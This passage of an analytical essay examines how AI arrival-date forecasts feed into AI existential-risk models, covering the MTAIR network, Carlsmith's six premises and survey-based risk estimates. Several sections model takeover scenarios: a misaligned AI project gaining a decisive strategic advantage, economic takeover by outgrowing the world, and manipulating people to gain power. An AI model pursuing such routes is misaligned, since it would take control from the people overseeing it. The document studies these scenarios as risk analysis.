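The NRC allows a simple point estimate for some purposes if the correlation is unimportant in the significant accident sequences, but notes that showing this can take as much work as including the correlation. It also warns against discarding sequences as too improbable before accounting for correlation, since leaving it out can make them look improbable. A modeller who removes unlikely branches from a risk network to keep it manageable could make the same error.

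### When the exported quantities are enough

Arrival date and takeoff speed may still leave out something that matters. To state the condition in general, let X be the quantities that the source model exports and U all of its other parameters. The coupling is lossless for the purpose of estimating risk if

P(C | X, U) = P(C | X)

That is, once the exported quantities X are known, also learning the source model's remaining parameters U would not change the probability of a catastrophe. The risk network can then average over X and ignore U.

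The condition fails if the forecasting model doesn't pass on a common cause of AI timing and risk. Cheap hardware, for example, brings AI sooner and lets more companies build it, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is careless. Suppose hardware is equally likely to turn out cheap or expensive, and AI arrives early in 80% of the futures with cheap hardware and 20% of those with expensive hardware. The risks are as follows.

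| Arrival | Cheap hardware, many developers | Expensive hardware, few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 20% |
| Late | 20% | 10% |

If the source model exports only the date, the risk modeller learns that early and late arrival are equally likely. Knowing nothing about hardware, the modeller might give its two possible prices equal weight at each date and get a risk of 35% for early arrival and 15% for late arrival, or 25% overall. But in the source model, four-fifths of the early arrivals happen because hardware is cheap. The correct figures are 44% and 12%, which average 28%. A more detailed timeline distribution wouldn't fix this, because it would still omit how likely each hardware price is at a given date.

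If the modeller put 44% and 12% in the table and kept exporting only the date, the total would be right, since the averaging formula holds whenever the conditional risks are right. But the table could mislead anyone who used the network to evaluate a policy. Suppose a government can delay the early arrivals without changing the price of hardware. According to the table, the risk in those futures would fall from 44% to 12%, but four-fifths of them would still have cheap hardware and many developers, so the risk would fall only to 18%. The table would also become wrong as soon as anyone updated the source model's hardware forecast, and nothing in the risk network would show the error.

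Statisticians who join separate models into one make the same condition explicit. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2016), in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, start from a construction called a Markov combination, in which two models share a link quantity φ. Leaving out the observed data, it has the form

p(φ, ψ₁, ψ₂) = p(φ) × p₁(ψ₁ | φ) × p₂(ψ₂ | φ)

For a timeline coupling, φ would be the quantities passed from the timeline model to the risk network, ψ₁ the timeline model's other parameters, and ψ₂ everything else in the risk network. The method assumes, without checking, that ψ₁ and ψ₂ are independent once φ is known. Anyone who passes only the forecast date between the models therefore assumes that hardware prices affect the risk of catastrophe only through that date.

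The assumption also limits which inputs the risk modeller can add from other sources. Suppose the modeller takes the date from a source model and asks a panel of experts how many companies will be building advanced AI. If the experts' answers also depend on hardware prices, the two inputs are linked through those prices, even though neither input includes them. Treating the inputs as independent would then repeat the error in the table.

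Most couplings are less formal than a Markov combination. A modeller runs one model and feeds a summary of its result into the next. Goudie and colleagues report that applied researchers often work this way, but that it is unclear what joint model this implies. In one of their examples, an influenza pandemic, one model used weekly counts of suspected cases in intensive care and another used other evidence about severity. The two models implied different priors for the quantity that linked them, and earlier researchers had used an approximation to pass information between them. The 2016 method replaces such conflicting priors with a single pooled one. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also treats differing priors as the case that needs particular care.

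An input node in a risk network has no distribution of its own, so the network can usually use the source model's distribution unchanged. Goudie and colleagues call this "dictatorial" pooling. It is reasonable if the source model includes all the evidence about dates. In a full joint model, though, information would also flow from the risk network back to the source model. For example, if dozens of companies could already afford the largest training runs, that would be evidence that hardware is cheap, and so that AI will arrive early. A one-way coupling leaves out that evidence unless someone adds it to the source model by hand.

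In biological anchors, the condition holds for hardware prices, but only because Cotra fixed them for each year. The model leaves open which anchor is right, and two futures with the same arrival date could carry different risks depending on the anchor. An AI trained on feedback that takes months to arrive might be more inclined to make long-term plans than one trained on feedback that arrives within seconds, and Carlsmith treats planning as part of what makes a system dangerous. A modeller who believes the anchor affects risk should pass it to the risk model along with the date.

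### How little can pass

The risk network may need only a small part of the information in the source model. Which summaries are enough depends on the formula that uses them.

Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, work out which summaries are needed when a decision draws on several panels of experts. Their example is a county council deciding whether to change how many pupils are eligible for free school meals. Doctors supply estimates about health, teachers about education, sociologists about social cohesion, and a further panel about cost. In practice, they say, such panels often pass each other only means, which can lead decision makers to choose a worse policy. They add that the price of oil and the weather both affect food production, transport and households' access to food. If separate panels oversee these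 three areas, each with its own view of oil prices, the combined system is inconsistent.

They call a system "adequate" if the panels' reports determine the expected score of every policy under consideration. When the score is a sum of products, with at most one factor from each panel in each product, reporting the mean of each factor is enough if the mean of each product equals the product of the means. They call this condition quasi independence. It is weaker than full independence because it applies only to products that appear in the formula. A factor can also be a function of a quantity. For example, if the score depends on the square of a quantity, the panel has to report the mean of the square, which it can calculate from the quantity's mean and variance. In an earlier paper on the same approach, *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*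 (2015), panels likewise provide only certain summaries of the variables they know about, not their beliefs about the whole system.

Applied to a timeline coupling, this gives something like a shopping list.

| How risk depends on the inputs | What the source model must pass |
|---|---|
| Straight line in the date, plus a fixed amount for fast takeoff | Mean date and overall probability of fast takeoff |
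| A curve in the date, plus a fixed amount for fast takeoff | Full distribution of dates and overall probability of fast takeoff |
| Effect of fast takeoff varies with the date, as in the example | Probability of each date, and of fast takeoff given each date |
| Something else in the source model also affects risk | The joint distribution, including that quantity |

Most risk networks probably need at least what is in the second and third rows. The straight line in the first row can hold only over a limited range, and a fast takeoff is probably more dangerous when there has been less time to prepare for it.

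A summary can be enough to answer one question but not another. Given the risks in the three-date example, the marginal distributions and the covariance of b and S would be enough to calculate the overall risk of 32.2%, but not how much of that risk comes from each date. Anyone deciding when a safety measure has to be ready would need that breakdown.

### Errors in the spread and errors in the decision

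A coupling can give the right overall probability and still misrepresent how risk varies between futures. In the version of the example where a fast takeoff adds 30 percentage points of risk at every date, the overall risk is 26.5% however dates and takeoffs are paired. But the most dangerous futures, with a fast takeoff in 2029 and a 50% risk, have a probability of 15% if date and takeoff speed are independent, 24% if early arrival tends to bring a fast takeoff, and 6% if it tends to bring a slow one.

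Someone who must act now and cares only about the probability of catastrophe can ignore this difference. It matters to a government that can wait for more evidence before acting, because the spread determines how likely it is to face a future that calls for emergency measures. It also matters to a regulator who wants to know how likely the risk is to exceed some limit. If the modeller replaced every input with its mean, the risk estimate would have no spread.

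Errors in ranking decisions are harder to spot because they can occur even when the error in the overall risk is small. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safety programmes. The first would halve the risk but won't be ready until 2033. The second would reduce the risk by a quarter and is ready now. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each would remove in the original three-date example.

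| What the network receives | Overall risk | Halve the risk from 2033 | Cut the risk by a quarter now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date only | 25% | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Independent marginal distributions | 27.3% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Joint distribution, early arrivals mostly fast | 32.2% | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Joint distribution, late arrivals mostly fast | 22.3% | 6.4 | 5.6 |

If we use only the median date, the first programme looks twice as good as the second, because it appears certain to be ready a year before AI arrives. But the full distribution includes a 30% chance that AI arrives in 2029. More than half of the total risk comes from that date, and the first programme does nothing to reduce it. Using only the median date therefore misstates the overall risk by only about two points, but misstates the value of the first programme by a factor of two.

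By contrast, the correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed moves the overall risk by about five points in either direction but hardly changes the value of the first programme, which takes effect only in 2034 and 2050. It can still change which programme is better: the second is better unless late arrivals tend to have fast takeoffs.

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of error in systems that first make forecasts and then choose the best action given those forecasts. One of its examples is deciding where to put facilities when both demand and travel times are uncertain. If the objective depends linearly on the forecasts, passing on the expected values is enough. If the objective multiplies two forecasts, and some hidden factor makes them vary together, the chosen action can be arbitrarily many times worse than the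 best one. In the paper's simulations, the loss grew with the correlation between travel times and demand.

They also assumed that the forecasts of the expected values were perfect, so the loss came entirely from what the forecasting stage left out. Better timeline forecasts would therefore not fix a coupling that passes on only averages. Their results show that the problem can be severe, but they don't show that it usually is. The unlimited losses come from cases constructed to be as bad as possible, and Cameron and colleagues could not get the raw data for any of the real applications they reviewed.

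Some decisions would survive all of these errors because the options differ so much in risk. McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, but would expose humanity to another year of natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which he puts at 0.0001%. If those were the only other dangers, no plausible mistake about dates or correlations would make delay the riskier choice. But he also counts risks from engineered pathogens and other technologies, and concludes that AI should be sped up if a year without superintelligent AI adds more than about one percentage point of risk.

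The coupling matters again near that threshold. In the three-date example with independent takeoffs, a one-year delay from the median date removes about 1.1 points of risk. Delaying all three dates by a year removes at least 1.9 points on average, because delay reduces risk most in the futures where AI arrives early. Both figures assume that risk falls linearly between the dates, and the second counts no benefit from delay after 2050. If the other risks came to 1.5 points a year, a planner using the median date would want to speed AI up, while one using the whole distribution would want to slow it down.

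## How did the MTAIR project build biological anchors into its risk network?

A modeller who rebuilds the source model inside the risk network doesn't have to choose which quantities to export. Any factor that affects both when transformative AI arrives and how dangerous it is can be a node with arrows to both. The fullest attempt at this is the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which began with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced eight posts about the project's attempt to turn such a diagram into software that could calculate probabilities. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022.

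The team built the network in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and running them as Monte Carlo simulations. The network estimates when HLMI might arrive. MTAIR defines HLMI as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. The team took most of its estimates of the compute needed for HLMI from Cotra, who had used them to forecast transformative AI.

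### From chips and budgets to a date

The compute available to an HLMI project in a given year is the project's budget divided by the price of compute. Cotra made the same calculation with a single trend line for each factor. MTAIR treats many of these trends as uncertain.

In the MTAIR model, compute per dollar grows at an uncertain rate until an uncertain year when manufacturers can no longer fit more transistors onto flat silicon chips. It then grows at a new rate, perhaps because of three-dimensional chips or optical computing, with some chance each year that growth ends. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, eventually caps compute per dollar unless engineers develop computers that avoid erasing bits.

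The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. It may follow the recent steep trend for some years, and then it grows with world GDP. A race between companies would raise it to the scale of a large technology firm's research spending. A major government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, comparable to spending on the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

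Two simulated futures in which HLMI arrives in 2045 can therefore differ in ways that affect risk. One might have cheap chips and a modest project, and the other expensive chips and a government crash programme. Cotra's fixed trends ruled out such differences.

On the other side of the comparison is the compute that HLMI requires. MTAIR estimates this from five anchors, four of them Cotra's.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Change from Cotra |
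|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation by a brain over 18 years, multiplied by a factor for what evolution built in before birth | Minor |
| Human genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | Minor |
| Neural network | A model that uses about as much compute as the brain | One anchor instead of three separate horizon lengths |
| Evolution | Computation needed to evolve intelligent life | Adds the environment, luck and engineers' shortcuts |
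| Deep learning extrapolation | How benchmark scores rise with training compute | New |

The evolution anchor changed most, because Cotra had used it as something close to an upper bound and the MTAIR team wanted a best estimate. The team added the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could be significant for creatures with tiny nervous systems, such as worms. It also accounted for luck, since rerunning evolution once might not be enough if most planets with jellyfish-like life never produce a technological species. It then divided the total by a speedup factor, because engineers could use smaller populations, select directly for intelligence and test each simulated animal briefly instead of running its whole life.

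The team planned to put a lognormal distribution around each anchor, so that the anchor's logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The weights on the anchors depend on other nodes, whereas Cotra set hers directly. For example, neuroscientific evidence that the brain has a simple design would raise the weight on the lifetime anchor.

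The team described the weighted combination of anchors as linear, which could mean either that each run picks one anchor at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, or that each run averages the anchors' values. Picking at random gives a mixture like Cotra's. With averaging, equal weights on 10^24 and 10^40 operations give 5 × 10^39, so the lower anchor has almost no effect. Only the random choice would carry the differences between the anchors into the rest of the network.

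MTAIR also includes requirements other than compute, and several routes to HLMI. Besides deep learning much like today's, these are evolutionary algorithms, hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods, designs inspired by cognitive science, emulation of a whole brain, and "neuromorphic" systems that copy only the brain's low-level workings. A seventh category covers methods nobody has proposed yet. A route usually succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, and the first route to succeed sets the date:

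T = minᵢ max(Hᵢ, Sᵢ)

Hᵢ is the year when route i has enough hardware, and Sᵢ is the year when its other requirements are in place. For deep learning, Sᵢ depends on suitable training data. For brain emulation, it depends on scanning technology, much more neuroscience, and overcoming legal and social resistance.

The team warned that errors in the estimates bias this formula in two directions. The route that appears earliest is likely to have been dated too early, while the requirement that appears to be met last on any route is likely to have been dated too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and did not correct for either.

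The answer depends on whether the routes share their errors. Suppose the true date for every hardware and software requirement is 2050, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten years early or ten years late. If the errors are independent, the date when both requirements are met on one route averages 2055, but the earliest such date across seven routes averages about 2043. If all the routes share the same two errors, the earliest date still averages 2055. MTAIR's routes all use the same hardware forecast, and two of them use the lifetime anchor, so their errors would be partly shared.

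### Beliefs that affect both dates and danger

The main advantage of rebuilding the source model is that a belief that changes the forecast date of HLMI can also change other parts of the network. One example is how hard it is to make a roughly human-level mind slightly more intelligent. If it is easy, lower anchors get more weight and several routes to HLMI become more likely to succeed, so the forecast date is earlier. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) use the same node, taking easy improvements as evidence that fewer breakthroughs remain before HLMI and that the economy will grow faster after it.

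The "hard paths hypothesis", that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence, works similarly. If it is true, developers will struggle to find suitable data for deep learning or suitable worlds for simulated evolution, so HLMI arrives later. In that case, HLMI also probably requires more separate breakthroughs, so the last one is less likely to cause a sudden jump in capability.

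Both beliefs link early arrival to an abrupt takeoff. How strongly the two are correlated depends on the strength of both arrows from the shared node. Suppose improvements are equally likely to be easy or hard, and early arrival and fast takeoff each have a probability of 90% if improvements are easy and 10% if they are hard. Then 41% of futures have both, compared with 25% if the two were independent. With a 40% risk of catastrophe when both occur and 10% otherwise, the overall risk rises from 17.5% to 22.3%. If the arrows were weaker, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, only 26% of futures would have both, and the risk would be 17.8%, close to the 17.5% under independence.

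A race to build HLMI is another common cause. It raises budgets and speeds up work on algorithms, so HLMI arrives sooner. Martin and Eth describe how it may also lead projects to keep discoveries secret and to absorb or eliminate their rivals, leaving fewer projects in control of HLMI. A risk modeller who received only the arrival date could not tell whether HLMI came early because of a race or because it was easy to build.

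Some arrows in MTAIR do not represent causes. A short timeline raises the probability that few breakthroughs remain, which Martin and Eth admit may feel backwards. This arrangement is fine for learning from evidence but could mislead someone testing a policy. If a tax on chips delayed HLMI by ten years, the network would raise the probability that more breakthroughs were needed and lower the probability of a sudden jump, even though the tax had not changed the technical problem. Making the number of breakthroughs a cause of the HLMI arrival date would fix this.

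### A date without a kind of HLMI

The model of separate routes is one of three methods that MTAIR uses to forecast HLMI. The other two are outside views, which rely on comparable developments or past trends without modelling how anyone would build HLMI.

One outside view simplifies an earlier method of Davidson's. If people have pursued HLMI for Y years without success, the probability that it arrives in the next year is

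P = 1 / (Y + m)

where m reflects how long comparable efforts took. As an illustration, the team considered nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. These produced two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year, which corresponds to an m of 44. Counting AI research from 1956, the probability for 2022 was 1/(66 + 44), or about 0.9%. Comparing HLMI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions instead gave 0.3%.

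Extended to 2050, these formulas give about a 21% and an 8% chance of HLMI by that year, while Cotra's best guess for transformative AI was about 50%. The team called its example dubious, and three projects are a tiny sample, but the gap shows how much the final date could depend on the weight given to each method.

The second outside view extrapolates either the automation of work until it reaches 100%, or progress in the subfields of AI until enough of them reach human level. It is not obvious how many are enough. If all of them are required, the forecast date for HLMI depends on the slowest subfield, but a threshold of half could put HLMI at a time when machines still fall short of human level in the other half.

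The network weights the three methods by how well similar methods suit other technologies, and the team described a simulated dice roll that selects one method for each run. If the roll selects an outside view, the run produces a date for HLMI but doesn't specify what kind of HLMI it is. Later nodes require the kind as an input, and the team asked readers how to supply it.

The modeller could fix this by drawing the kind of HLMI at random from the route model's overall frequencies, but the kind would then no longer depend on the date. Suppose half the route model's runs are early and half late, and brain emulation accounts for 10% of the early ones and 70% of the late ones. Its overall share is 40%, so a random draw would put emulation in 40% of the early futures that came from an outside view, four times its share of the route model's early runs. Drawing the kind from route-model runs with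 a similar date would avoid this, but the modeller would then be relying on the route model for the kind of HLMI in the same runs where another method had replaced its date.

Outside views also weaken the correlations that come from shared beliefs. The team describes them as using hardware trends but not the difficulty of improving intelligence. If the route model has half the weight and the methods agree on the overall probability of early arrival, the shared belief in the earlier example raises the share of futures with both early arrival and fast takeoff to 33% instead of 41%. The risk is then 19.9% instead of 22.3%. This may be reasonable if the outside views are right, but the modeller should know that the weights affect the correlation as well as the arrival date.

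### Growth and spending without feedback

A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so the MTAIR network cannot represent two quantities that keep affecting each other. The team named two loops it had left out. AI that falls short of HLMI could raise GDP, which would pay for more AI. Spending on hardware could also lower hardware prices through economies of scale, or raise them through higher demand.

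The GDP loop might not matter much by itself. If early AI raised growth from 3% to 10% a year for a decade, GDP would end up about twice as large as without it, and so would a budget fixed as a share of GDP. At Cotra's rate of falling prices, doubling the budget adds as much compute as about two and a half years of hardware progress. A loop in which better AI attracts a growing share of investment could have a much larger effect. Two later models, Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, recalculate such effects at each step.

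MTAIR includes some of AI's contribution to its own development. Early AI can speed up algorithmic progress, and AI-led hardware research is one possible source of growth after today's chips reach their limits. These are one-way arrows, so the acceleration they produce does not grow as AI improves. Acyclic networks usually represent a loop by giving each year its own copy of the variables, so that AI in 2030 affects spending in 2031. A network as large as MTAIR's would then need many times more nodes.

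### Takeoff, safety research and failure modes

MTAIR measures takeoff speed by how quickly the world economy grows once HLMI has matured. If using AI to improve AI leads to an intelligence explosion, each economic doubling comes sooner than the last. Otherwise, the economy moves to a new steady growth rate. Martin and Eth suggest that extrapolating from past transitions alone would give a doubling time of days to weeks, and they planned to put a lognormal distribution around an adjusted estimate.

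They adjust it for the difficulty of further improvements and for any upper limit on intelligence, but not for how quickly computing power is growing when HLMI arrives. That growth was one of the main reasons compute-based models link early arrival to a short takeoff. MTAIR therefore keeps the part of this correlation that comes from beliefs about intelligence and drops much of the part that comes from hardware.

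The kind of HLMI matters more for whether abilities jump suddenly. A brain emulation that is 99% complete may have far less than 99% of the finished system's abilities, so completing it could produce a very large jump. Deep learning systems might improve more gradually as developers add compute. The kind of HLMI also affects how many projects end up with it, because kinds differ in their fixed costs and in how easily systems can exchange improvements.

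Martin and Eth don't make the intelligence explosion depend directly on which kind of HLMI comes first. They argue that if the first kind can't produce an explosion but another can, somebody will eventually build the other. This is plausible if the question is whether an explosion ever happens, but a delay of decades between the two kinds could change the risk considerably.

The HLMI arrival date has its most direct effect on safety research. One part of the network covers iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for using teams of AI systems to help train more capable ones. This research must produce a usable method before HLMI arrives, so the network compares two uncertain dates. A warning sign that HLMI is close can speed up the research. As with the funder's choice between two safety programmes, using a single arrival date would misstate the chance that the research is ready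 in time.

The team considered this part of the network much less finished than the rest. They often could not tell how a research programme was supposed to reduce risk, or how valuable partial success would be. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) adds that early HLMI that emulates or imitates humans might advance safety research faster than capabilities. The kind of HLMI therefore affects both how dangerous a future is and how much help researchers get.

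Their final outputs are two groups of routes to an existential catastrophe. In the first, a misaligned project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to neutralize any opposition. In the second, people lose control gradually or through competition between many systems, without any single winner. A fast takeoff makes the first group more likely by widening the leader's advantage. It also leaves less time to correct misaligned systems, which matters in both groups.

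One calculation of strategic advantage reuses the budget from the hardware forecast. A project takes over economically if it can outgrow the rest of the world before its competitors catch up. If the project starts at 0.25% of the world economy and the rest of the world doesn't grow, it needs about 8.6 doublings to exceed half of the world economy. That takes under nine months if it doubles monthly and nearly nine years if it doubles yearly.

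A larger budget therefore brings HLMI forward and also gives the project a head start on takeover. A model that linked the two only by date would miss this connection. But the head start is small compared with the effect of growth, because a project a tenth as large would need only about three more doublings. Cottier and colleagues treat economic takeover as the most demanding case, since an AI system might gain power by manipulating people long before it controlled half the economy.

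They acknowledge that this part of the network is too binary. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, as well as worlds with both aligned and misaligned HLMI. A precise joint distribution of dates and takeoff speeds would lose some of its value as an input to nodes this coarse.

### What the team ran

The 2021 posts describe a detailed structure in working software, but they report no timeline distribution or probability of catastrophe calculated from it. A team member said that users could already enter their own numbers and see updated results, but that much of the quantitative work and the formal elicitation of experts' judgements still had to be done.

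Most of the numbers given are illustrations or placeholders, including the yearly probabilities from the outside views and the government project's 1% of GDP. Martin and Eth proposed ranges for "few", "intermediate" and "huge" numbers of breakthroughs, but had not decided what counts as a breakthrough. For each kind of HLMI, they used a fixed probability that a system with slightly too little hardware would be almost as capable as HLMI, and said that this needed much more detail. The lognormal distributions for the anchors and for economic growth were still only planned. The team had no good method for estimating when the software for hybrid or cognitive-science systems would be ready.

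Filling in such a network takes many judgements. For example, the number of remaining breakthroughs depends on the kind of HLMI, the difficulty of improving intelligence, the hard paths hypothesis and the timeline. With seven kinds of HLMI, two answers to each of the next two questions and three periods for the date, an expert would have to give probabilities for the three levels of breakthroughs in each of 84 combinations. A modeller could replace this table of probabilities with a simpler formula, but the formula's assumptions would then determine the correlations.

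Before asking experts for probabilities, the team wanted to check that they used terms the same way. It designed an exercise in which experts would sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices, but in 2021 it had tried this only internally. The 2022 summary report still describes an initial implementation that *can* incorporate probability estimates. According to Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, the first phase produced influence diagrams, and a second phase to quantify selected parts was under way.

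MTAIR's design can pass a joint distribution from the timeline forecast to the risk estimate, but nobody could measure how much the correlations changed that estimate because the network was not fully quantified. The quantified Analytica model that the team published in 2023 was far smaller and followed Carlsmith's six premises.

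## What is lost when a timeline enters as the probability of arrival by one year?

The six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) use only one fact about timelines, the probability that building APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. Carlsmith puts this probability at 65%. Later modellers reused the figure, first with a range of uncertainty around it and then as one point on a line of probabilities that rises each year. One in effect multiplied the probability by itself, and none recovered the distribution over arrival dates behind it.

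### Where the 65% came from

Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities are as follows.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build APS systems and can afford to | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
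| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%.

Carlsmith's first number, 65%, is his own subjective forecast, informed by several investigations, including Cotra's biological anchors model, which gives transformative AI a probability of more than 65% by 2070. He also draws on Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 54% chance of human–machine "intelligence parity" by 2040, and on a 2017 survey of experts. The experts put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 at more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording. No formula connects Cotra's curve to Carlsmith's number, so rerunning her model with new inputs would not change it.

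Carlsmith also had a reason not to copy her figure. He needs a cause of AI takeover, but as he points out, a takeover would itself be transformative, so the transformation is a result he is trying to forecast.

In Cotra's best guess, roughly three-quarters of the arrivals before 2070 happen by 2050. Carlsmith's single number has no room for that information.

### What the other five premises assume about dates

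Carlsmith encourages readers who disagree with his 65% probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 to substitute their own. Raising it to 90% gives an overall risk of 7.1%, and raising it to 100% gives only 7.9%, so a forecaster whose median moved from 2050 to 2032 would see little change in the result. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change in timeline alone could not have raised it that far, so if he was still using the same six premises, he must also have raised the probability of at least one of the others.

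The other premises also depend on dates, though less visibly. In explaining his 40% for the difficulty of alignment, Carlsmith remarks that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim for. A reader who expects APS systems in 2030 but changes only the first premise's probability keeps a 40% that allows for more research time than the new forecast leaves. The fifth premise similarly depends on takeoff speed. Carlsmith thinks a rapid rise in capabilities would leave less time to learn from failures and correct them, so his 40% for that premise must be some kind of average over fast and slow takeoffs.

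To see how much this could matter, suppose the last five premises together have a 12% chance of coming true if APS systems arrive by 2040, and a 5% chance if they arrive between 2041 and 2070. (The numbers are invented, but for the middle row of the table they reproduce Carlsmith's total.)

| Timeline | Arrival by 2040 | Arrival 2041–2070 | Total by 2070 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 50% | 15% | 65% | 6.8% |
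| Middle | 27% | 38% | 65% | 5.1% |
| Mostly late | 10% | 55% | 65% | 4.0% |

Carlsmith's multiplication gives 5.1% in all three cases.

The arrival date also matters because all six premises have to come true by 2070. Systems that become feasible in 2068 have two years to be deployed, seek power and succeed. If these steps take ten years, arrivals after 2060 would be too late. In the middle row, if the later arrivals are spread evenly, that would remove about 13 of the 65 percentage points. Someone estimating the later premises needs to allow for this, and can't do so from the 65% alone.

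Carlsmith warns that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. As a partial remedy, he restates his argument with fewer premises in an appendix. He also mentions trying a rough simulation that drew each premise's probability from a range, an idea that others later developed much further.

### Adding a spread to each probability

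Experts disagree widely about Carlsmith's probabilities. The spread of their estimates is one measure of second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about what a probability should be. The MTAIR team's 2023 Analytica model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, includes this uncertainty for all six premises. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, had asked reviewers of his report for their own estimates, and the team fitted a distribution to the estimates for each premise.

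The team used logit-normal distributions, which are bell curves on the logit scale. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), so every simulated probability stays between 0% and 100%. With a median of 65% and a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, about two-thirds of the draws fall between 41% and 83%.

The reviewers nearly agreed on the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. But they disagreed so widely on the timeline premise that the fitted distribution is almost flat. Under that distribution, an expert is nearly as likely to put the probability of APS systems by the deadline at 20% as at 80%.

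The model calculates only from the user's six probability estimates, and the deadline is not an input. Users can choose a year other than 2070, but they then have to revise the estimates by hand.

One setting starts from Carlsmith's six estimates and gradually widens the spread around each. As the spread grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The reason can be seen with just two independent factors, each equally likely to be 20%, 50% or 80%. Multiplying the middle values gives 25%. The nine possible products are 4%, 10%, 10%, 16%, 16%, 25%, 40%, 40% and 64%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 16%, because one low factor is enough to make a product low.

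The MTAIR team calls the apparent fall in risk from greater uncertainty an illusion. The probability of catastrophe is the mean of the distribution, and the mean has barely changed. The team also shows that the effect reverses if we model survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose the two factors are the chances of solving two problems, and humanity survives only if it solves both. The same uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival from 25% to 16%, so the risk seems to rise from 75% to 84%.

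The mean dips slightly in the Analytica model because the team kept each input's median fixed while widening its distribution. As a logit-normal distribution widens in this way, its mean moves towards 50%. The shift is small for moderate spreads, but six factors of 50% multiply to only 1.6%, so extremely wide distributions could also produce a fall in the mean that looks real. Holding each input's mean fixed avoids this.

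All of this relies on the six inputs being independent. The team says their covariances are probably not zero, but the model leaves them out. Suppose half the experts give 85% for the timeline premise and 12% for the other five combined, while the other half give 45% and 4%. Treating the two answers as independent gives an average risk of 5.2%, but multiplying each expert's own answers before averaging gives 6.0%. If the experts with short timelines instead gave 4% for the other premises and the rest gave 12%, the average would be 4.4%.

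### Is the risk really below 3%?

Alex Bates makes a more ambitious claim in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay he posted under the name Froolow. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps much like Carlsmith's. His simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers, and repeats this many times. Most of the products are low, for the same reason as in the two-factor example, even though the ordinary averages of the survey answers indicated a risk between 10% and 50%.

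His two claims need different support. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world concerns the median, and it follows from the simulation if we accept the survey answers and the independence of the steps. But that doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. Imagine 100 possible worlds, of which 60 have a risk of 1%, 30 have a risk of 10% and 10 have a risk of 50%. Most of these worlds are quite safe, and the median risk is 1%. If we don't know which world is ours, though, our probability of catastrophe should be the mean, 8.6%, and five of those 8.6 percentage points come from the ten most dangerous worlds.

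The essay's title alludes to an earlier paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. In that paper, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found that including uncertainty about each factor greatly raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. The MTAIR team accepts that result and explains why it doesn't apply to AI risk. The Fermi calculation gives the probability that the number of other civilizations is below one, which rises when the distribution is wider. AI risk is calculated as the average of a probability, and a wider distribution can leave that average unchanged.

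Bates has a stronger case when he recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. If most of the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, it would be very valuable to know whether ours is one of them. Unlike an average, his distribution can show whether the danger is concentrated in this way.

The essay was an entry in a contest whose question assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, so Bates's calculation omits the timeline premise. His survey did ask when respondents expected AGI, and seven said after 2070 and three said 2070 exactly. Bates found no significant difference in risk estimates between respondents who expected AGI earlier and those who expected it later, and pooled them. This is some evidence against a strong link between timelines and perceived risk, but with so few late forecasters, the survey could have detected only a very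 large difference.

### A straight line to 2070

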